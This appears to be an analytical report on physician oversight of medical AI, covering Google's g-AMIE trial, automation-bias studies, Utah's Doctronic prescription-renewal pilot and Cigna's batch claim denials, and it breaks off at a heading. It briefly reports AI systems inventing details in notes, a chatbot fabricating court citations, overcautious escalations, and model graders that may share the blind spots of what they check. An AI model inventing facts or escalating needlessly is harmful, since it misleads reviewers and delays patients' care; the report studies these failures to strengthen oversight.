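1. A dialogue agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, asks about symptoms and medical history by text. It forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks more questions to narrow it down.
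2. A guardrail agent checks each message before the patient sees it. If the message contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, up to three times.
3. The dialogue agent summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
4. Another agent writes a medical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
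5. The physician reads the note beside the full transcript and can edit any part of it. They then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The physician reviews the AI's work before release but doesn't have to be available while the patient is typing. Alan Health, a telehealth company, demands more of doctors, who must rate every reply from its chatbot Mo within 15 minutes.

### A patient with stomach pain

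In one of the simulated consultations, an actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with a burning pain in her stomach. She told g-AMIE that she sometimes took omeprazole for heartburn and ibuprofen for headaches. g-AMIE had not asked about blood, but when it summarised her history and asked what it had missed, she added that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. She also asked whether she might have cancer, and g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities but that a doctor would review her case.

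The note listed a peptic ulcer as the most likely diagnosis and recommended an urgent endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach), a drug to reduce stomach acid and a referral to a specialist. The physician approved the message after adding a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, especially with blood or severe pain.

That was a useful addition, but the message's list of things to avoid (spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol) left out ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers. The clinician who took the same case in one of the comparison groups included advice to avoid this type of painkiller in the plan. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that the physician reviewing g-AMIE's draft did not name the acid-reducing drug or its dose.

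### The simulated trial

The trial used 60 scenarios. Half involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently, and half were more difficult. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The trial included 20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Most of the physicians had five years' experience or less. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE, and wrote their own notes and patient messages.

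Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed all the drafts. 19 independent physicians then rated the consultations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. Neither the reviewers nor the raters knew who had taken the history.

| | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
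| Important warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

An AI grader produced the figures for diagnoses and plans by comparing the notes with each scenario's answer key. The independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans higher overall, although the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better on follow-up. All three groups missed most of the recommended next steps.

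The compliance figures depend on what counts as advice. Only one person rated each consultation, and three medical students who had labelled earlier AMIE conversations agreed on 80% of the messages. Some breaches were obvious, such as a physician telling a patient that he or she would order blood tests before the reviewer had seen the plan. The raters found that g-AMIE had definitely given advice in none of its consultations, the physicians in 15% of theirs and the other clinicians in 5%.

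The comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage because they had to follow a procedure designed for an AI system. Doctors learn to discuss possible diagnoses as they question a patient, but in this trial they had to avoid doing so. They also had to consult by text, without training in the new procedure. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, say that the trial probably significantly underestimates clinicians and doesn't show that g-AMIE is superior to them. The patients were actors, and the scenarios were not representative of an ordinary clinic.

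### Whether the edits improved the drafts

On average, reviewers thought 40% of the sections they read needed an edit that was likely to matter clinically. They often added tests or more urgent care, and shortened g-AMIE's long notes. They also corrected invented details, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as misremembered details were in the clinicians' notes. A reviewer can catch an invented symptom by reading the transcript, but not a symptom that nobody asked about.

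The edits did not reliably improve the drafts. Judging by the independent raters' scores, editing improved the diagnoses in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. Editing improved the diagnoses in 12 of the primary care physicians' cases and 10 of the other clinicians'. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to improve the advice on follow-up but worsen the choice of tests.

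Part of the difference may be statistical, because g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better and so had less room to improve and more room to get worse. Reviewers and raters may also have imagined different settings, and a test that makes sense in a hospital may be impractical in a small clinic. Some reviewers were trying to make the notes suitable for billing, which the raters did not assess. The reviewers also had only two options at the end, whereas in practice they might have phoned the patient or ordered a blood test before deciding.

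Even so, the raters thought the reviewer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. This should worry a hospital that relies on review to correct a system's mistakes. The trial gives little reason to think a physician's approval made g-AMIE's diagnoses more accurate, although the approval did make a licensed person responsible for the advice.

Other trials have found similar problems when physicians use AI as an adviser. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. Bokov and colleagues describe two later trials in which AI improved physicians' work, but physicians with AI didn't clearly outperform AI alone.

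### Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

Vedadi and colleagues did not plant errors for reviewers to find, so their trial can't show how often a reviewer would catch a dangerous one. Experiments on automation bias come closer to measuring this, because researchers know which advice is wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

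| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The drop might be larger or smaller in a real clinic, where users would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

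The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without AI. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its system is wrong to judge whether the advice does more good than harm.

Two studies of pathologists and other experts examining tissue found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgment in 29. Under time pressure, they didn't follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further off. The numbers are too small to settle the effect of time pressure,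 an effect that matters for any system that gives reviewers a daily target.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a lung cancer model. They lost accuracy by adopting a wrong answer from the model in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so this happened in about 10% of its errors. The 0.2% figure describes the harm to patients while the model is this accurate, but the 10% figure is more useful for judging pathologists as a safeguard because it would stay relevant if the model made more mistakes.

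### Attempts to reduce automation bias

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In 2025 they had designed a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, to compare AI-trained physicians who received erroneous AI recommendations with those who received error-free ones. The physicians could choose whether to use the advice.

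In the 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a green, yellow or red light based on the average rating by three AI models from different families.

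Reviewers then scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. All the physicians had been trained to use AI, which suggests that training alone leaves room for improvement.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The light might also work less well on a system's own mistakes than on planted ones. If the three models all missed the same error, as model graders sometimes do, the physician would see a green light. A hospital could test this by collecting real errors from its own system and checking what colour the light shows for each.

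Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the system showed a visual explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more, and that people rely more on AI when its advice is harder to check. g-AMIE's transcript should help with checking, since a reviewer can compare a claimed symptom with the patient's own words, but the reviewer can't use it to determine whether an unusual diagnosis is right.

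### Supervising AMIE with real patients

Google supervised AMIE much more closely in its first study with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version used newer Gemini models and could give patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician.

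One of seven trained physicians watched each conversation live through a video call with screen sharing. The physician had to stop the conversation if anyone was at immediate risk, AMIE had caused the patient serious distress, the conversation might lead to clinical harm, or the patient wanted to end it. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient, answered concerns and corrected any errors.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors spoke to patients three times: one asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors made corrections or additions in up to six conversations. The Lancet published the AMIE study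 in October 2026, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

No stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help for mental health problems.

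AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and the first diagnosis on the list matched it for 55. Three physicians established the eventual diagnosis from medical records eight weeks later. For 52 patients, no diagnostic test had confirmed it. The clinicians who saw these patients had received AMIE's list beforehand, so the list may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to judge it. Brodeur and colleagues report that accuracy remained high among the 46 patients with a confirming test.

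Independent physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as the clinicians', but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's plans were recorded only for research and never reached the patients or their clinicians.

In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. This was partly because the transcripts came by email instead of through the clinic's usual records system. Missing them did little harm here because the clinicians were going to examine the patients anyway, but g-AMIE's patients would have had to wait until someone read their notes.

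Live supervision takes at least as much physician time as the chat itself. That is reasonable for a first study, but it doesn't help a clinic short of doctors. Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care. It has also tested AMIE in simulated video consultations, and still describes it as a research system.

### How many consultations one physician can review

The formula for review hours can be turned around to estimate how many consultations one physician can handle:

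consultations per day = hours worked × 60 / (share reviewed × reviewers per item × minutes per review)

One physician reviews each g-AMIE consultation. Vedadi and colleagues found that a review took about 60% as long as a physician's full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. If a text consultation takes 20 minutes, a review takes 12, and a physician could do 40 reviews in eight hours.

Reviewers declined to send g-AMIE's message in 6.7% of cases, so those patients also need a follow-up consultation. The last column below assumes each follow-up takes as long as an ordinary text consultation.

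| Length of a text consultation | Time per review | Consultations in 8 hours without AI | Reviews in 8 hours | Reviews in 8 hours, including follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 minutes | 32 | 53 | 48 |
| 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 24 | 40 | 36 |
| 30 minutes | 18 minutes | 16 | 27 | 24 |

Goh and colleagues timed physicians on a similar task. Those with access to GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds (just under nine minutes) to work through a written case. At that pace, a physician could review about 55 cases in eight hours, not counting follow-ups. g-AMIE's reviewers would probably get through fewer, because they also had to edit a long note and a message to the patient.

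A physician who spent a full day reviewing could therefore check an estimated 35 to 55 consultations. Few could keep that up, since the reviewers in Google's trial found the work mentally demanding. With six hours of reviewing a day, the estimate falls to about 26 to 41.

In the table, a physician who reviews g-AMIE's work can handle about one and a half times as many patients as one who consults by text alone, whatever the length of the consultation. The gain over spoken consultations may be smaller, because talking is usually faster than typing. Vedadi and colleagues say that reviewing later removes the bottleneck of clinician availability. Physicians no longer need to be free at a particular moment, but they still have to work most of the hours. If each physician did 36 reviews a day, a service with one million consultations a day would need nearly 28,000 physicians to review them.

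Shorter notes would speed up review, since g-AMIE's were longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review. But the time a clinic can save this way is limited. A target of 200 reviews a day would leave less than two and a half minutes for each, which is closer to the very fast sign-off in insurance denials than to the review Google tested.

A clinic could save far more physician time by having physicians check only a sample of consultations. If they read one in ten, at 12 minutes each, one physician could cover 400 consultations a day. g-AMIE doesn't allow this, because a physician must approve all advice before patients receive it. The clinic would have to let the system advise most patients directly and accept that physicians would find some mistakes afterwards or not at all. Utah is moving towards less physician review in stages, but for prescription renewals, a much narrower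 task than diagnosing a new illness.

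## Utah's staged review of AI prescription renewals

People who take medicine for a long-term condition need a new authorisation when their refills run out, and clinicians often grant it without speaking to them. Since December 2025, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled some of these requests in Utah. Physicians approve every renewal at first, then check renewals after they have gone out, and eventually review only a small sample.

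State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can set state rules aside for a limited time to test a product if the agency that regulates the field consents. Here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025, and the system went live in December, as Deseret News (2026) reported. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it in January 2026 as the first programme of its kind in the country, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

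### What the system checks

The signed terms, which include Doctronic's own proposal, are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A renewal goes as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system reads the drug and dose from the photograph, matches the name to the patient, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records.
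3. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had.
4. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacy receives the prescription with a label saying that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

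The system must pass a case to a physician if the records conflict, the case exceeds set limits on complexity, the medicine may be causing complications, or a newer prescription lists a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

The AI may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. It can renew only drugs on an approved list, which originally had 192 entries for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic left injectable drugs off the list. Most of the listed drugs are routine, but they include apixaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

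### The three stages

The posted agreement describes three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In the third phase, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

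Published accounts differ on these numbers. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* puts the first phase at 250 renewals for each class of drug. HLTH (2026) describes 250 refills in total, then a period in which physicians check 10% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for the second phase.

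The state has since changed the first number. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved its advance. The page lists no change to the second phase, so the requirement to review every case afterwards apparently still applies. The 10% figure matches only the upper end of the third phase.

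Counting by group makes the first phase much longer. The drug list has at least nine classes, including heart drugs, mental health drugs and eye drops. If those are the groups, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. Without this change, Doctronic could have met the threshold mostly with blood pressure tablets and then begun renewing blood thinners without prior approval.

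The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that the system must reach to advance to the next stage. A regulator who has to choose the pass mark after seeing the results may find it hard to hold the system back.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the state's data for the first five months, when the pilot was still in phase one:

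- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician.
- The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.
- In 97% of recommended renewals, either the first physician or a second one considered the renewal appropriate.
- Physicians thought that 31% of clinical escalations were too cautious.

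The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the second physician's review could only raise the acceptance rate. Out of every 100 recommendations, the first physician accepted 91 and questioned nine. The second physician reviewed only those nine and accepted six, which brought the total to 97.

Suppose the second physician had read all 100 recommendations and also questioned nine, three that the first physician had questioned and six from the 91 the first had accepted. Both physicians would then have accepted 85 recommendations, and at least one would have accepted 97. The appeals in the 2009 TREC exercise had a similar flaw, because the teams chose which labels the senior lawyer reconsidered.

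*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the state's medical board, says the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The published percentages aren't enough to confirm this, because they include second opinions only on disputed cases. In most of those cases, the second physician disagreed with the first.

Across all requests, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was roughly 0.61. This assumes that every escalation was clinical and that "too cautious" meant the physician would have renewed the prescription. On those assumptions, Doctronic's system agreed with physicians about 85% of the time. Physicians favoured renewal in about 74% of cases, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them about 74% of the time.

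Even that may be too high, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and were checking a recommendation the AI had already made. Some may have accepted a renewal they would have questioned if they had seen the request without the recommendation. As with g-AMIE's notes, the reviewers also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they couldn't spot a symptom it hadn't asked about.

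Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If physicians reviewed 100 recommendations, an observed agreement of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would be 89% to 93%. Readers could work out the actual range if the state published the counts next to the percentages.

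After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement between the AI and its physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

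### What 250 clean cases can show

A first phase without a serious error would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This shortcut is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

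| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first phase is good at exposing common faults. If 1% of renewals contained a serious error, physicians would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one in 250 cases. But if the rate were 1 in 1,000, they would see none more than three-quarters of the time. Even if no serious errors were found in either phase, and each of the second phase's 1,000 patients had one renewal, an error rate of 1 in 420 would still be plausible. At 10,000 renewals a month, that rate would produce about 24 serious errors.

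These limits also assume that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 cases with no reported errors rule out only error rates above 2.4%, and showing that errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes 60,000 cases instead of 30,000. The state could estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting some among the real requests in phase one, when a physician can still stop them from reaching a pharmacy.

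The cases must also come from the same system. Doctronic intends to update its AI using clinical outcomes, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. After a substantial change, the earlier version's clean record is weaker evidence about the new one.

Having physicians read 30,000 renewals would not be especially expensive. At three minutes each and Mercor's reported average rate, it would cost about $165,000. Patients wouldn't have to wait if physicians read the renewals after they were issued, as in phase two. The state could reasonably extend that phase well beyond 1,000 patients before reviewing only a sample.

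None of this shows whether the AI is more dangerous than current practice, because physicians and their staff also make mistakes with renewals. In a fairer test, physicians outside the company would decide the same requests without seeing the AI's recommendations, and a separate panel would judge both sets of decisions.

### Rare errors in a small sample

By the third phase, physicians would read only 5% to 10% of renewals. Suppose the system issues 120,000 renewals a year. The table shows what physicians would find in a year by reading a random sample, if they recognised every error in it.

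| True rate of serious errors | Errors in a year | Expected in a 5% sample | Chance that a 5% sample contains none | Chance that a 10% sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,200 | 60 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 120 | 6 | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 0.6 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 94% | 89% |

If one renewal in 10,000 had a serious error, twelve patients a year would receive a dangerous prescription. A 5% sample of renewals would more likely than not include none of those prescriptions.

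Physicians could find more errors with the same effort by concentrating on risky drugs. Suppose blood thinners made up 5% of renewals but half the serious errors. Reading all the blood thinner renewals would cover half the serious errors, ten times as many as a random 5% sample of all renewals. They would still need to read a small random sample of the other renewals, in case errors occurred where nobody expected them.

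Doctronic's plan also includes alerts for dangerous drug interactions and a model grader that reads every conversation. Both could flag suspicious cases for physicians, but the grader may miss the same things as the system it checks. Pharmacists and patients will also report some problems, but a patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may not notice anything for months.

Sampling would also save less work than the 5% figure suggests, because physicians must still handle every escalation. If 28% of 10,000 requests went to a physician and physicians sampled 5% of the rest, they would read 2,800 escalated cases and 360 sampled ones. Eliminating the escalations that physicians thought too cautious would cut their total work by about a quarter. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but Doctronic would still save its physicians' time.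 Commenting on the five-month data, it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it isn't in a hurry to reduce it.

### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board also argued that renewals are more than paperwork, because each one requires someone to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check whether the medicine still works. Without this review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

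The state refused the next day. The heads of its licensing division and AI office replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and complained that the board should have agreed on it in a public meeting. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

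The state's reply is a good argument against suspending phase one. It is a weaker answer to the board's broader concern, because the later phases are meant to let renewals go out without a physician's approval. The AI asks many of the questions the board considers essential, but the pilot has to establish whether it asks them well enough. Agreement with the company's own physicians isn't enough to show that.

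In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board about the pilot. It urged the board to press for strong safeguards, continued physician oversight, and consistency with established standards of medical practice. It did not ask the board to oppose all use of AI in renewals.

Some critics are more worried about accountability. TechTarget reports that Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello wrote in JAMA Health Forum that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an AI error injures a patient. She also warned that a company might change its tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Mello is now listed as a member of Utah's advisory group on healthcare AI.

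The agreement leaves patients free to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

A physician's name remains on every prescription renewed by AI in Utah, but the threat of professional discipline behind it is weaker. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Yet under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division will not enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. The Federation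 of State Medical Boards, by contrast, wants the physician to be ultimately responsible for the use of AI.

### The case for easier renewals

The state's strongest argument is that patients can also be harmed when they can't get a renewal. Its memorandum gives estimates that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. Doctronic's proposal adds that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. An AI that answers within minutes could help someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets and would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment.

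The 125,000 deaths don't measure what faster renewals could prevent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the medicine. After three months, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

The memorandum also argues that the AI should not have to meet a higher standard than existing services. Clinicians often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many medicines without contacting the prescriber. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose full records they have never seen.

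This comparison is reasonable, but the memorandum describes its limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's system relies on the patient's answers and a prescription history, which may not show that a kidney is failing or that a specialist decided to stop the drug. Missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

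The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free video visit, but decided this would exclude too many people. It recommended that Doctronic offer both and record why patients decline. One of its reasons was that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, where the office says kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring current laboratory results for several others.

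Its proposals for these higher-risk drugs are more convincing:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, for preventing clots | Ask about bleeding before every refill; limit the first refill to 30 days; require a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results |
| Prednisone, when used long term | Require a physician visit at 60 days, then every quarter |
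| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. Safeguards like these may protect patients better than reviewing a 5% sample of all renewals, because they send the patients most likely to be harmed to a physician. They also reduce the convenience that is the main reason for the programme.

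### First prescriptions and outside evaluators

Utah added three pilots in October 2026, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. August AI will renew prescriptions, as Doctronic and Legion Health already do. Expect Fitness will provide care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health will diagnose acne and issue first prescriptions for it. All three could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

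*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service, which costs from $4.99 a month, is the first in Utah in which AI may start a treatment. Starting a treatment is harder than renewing one because it requires a diagnosis. The state has limited the possible harm by allowing only low-risk creams and gels, which rules out isotretinoin and all other oral drugs. The system must also block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

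The review rules are also stricter than Doctronic's original terms. In the first stage, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription. The AI advances only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never misses a situation in which it should stop. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out, and later review at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

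Nolla's agreement rate will depend heavily on how it counts agreement. Doctronic's system would fail a 95% threshold on the first reviewer's verdict (91%) but pass if approval from either of two reviewers were enough (97%). Two physicians read every acne case, so the state can avoid this problem by counting agreement only when both independently accept the AI's decision.

Nolla's contract also deals with one of the complaints about Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for medical harm from the AI's outputs.

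Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced outside evaluators together with the new pilots. Auditing firms and academic health organisations will read de-identified decision logs and test the systems' safeguards. They will also vet new proposals, of which the state counted about 40 in its presentation to the board. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it, so an independent check of its results would have been most useful before then.

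Outside physicians could re-review a random sample of Doctronic's approved renewals, including those the first reviewer accepted, to check whether the 91% figure is too high or too low. They couldn't easily learn from anonymous logs whether a patient later went to hospital with a bleed. Someone would have to link the renewals to hospital records to find that out. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of Utah's health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's programme. They would be well placed to link the records.

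## Sign-off at high volume: insurance denials and court filings

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, physicians approve each AI prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, also had to approve decisions prepared by software, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Lawyers have signed court papers citing cases that a chatbot made up. At Cigna and in these court filings, a qualified person took formal responsibility for the result without checking much of it.

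### How Cigna's doctors refused claims

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's system in 2023, using internal records and interviews with former employees. Cigna calls it PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It works after treatment, when the bill arrives:

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary.
2. Software compares the codes on the bill with the list.
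3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the claim goes into a batch for a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs the whole batch electronically, and each patient receives a denial letter with a doctor's name on it.

Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, including 121,000 refused by one doctor. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said of the process, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

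Signing off 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At three minutes each, it would take 15,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 47 doctors.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician, and the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside doctor then read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor's letter referred to the records, so a doctor who opens the file can still make a poor decision.

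Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor look at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the list cost about the same. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test and estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost.

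A quicker individual check might still have been affordable. Three minutes of a doctor's time costs $5.50 at the average rate reported for Mercor's contractors, although finding the right records would add to the cost. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors.

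### Cigna's defence

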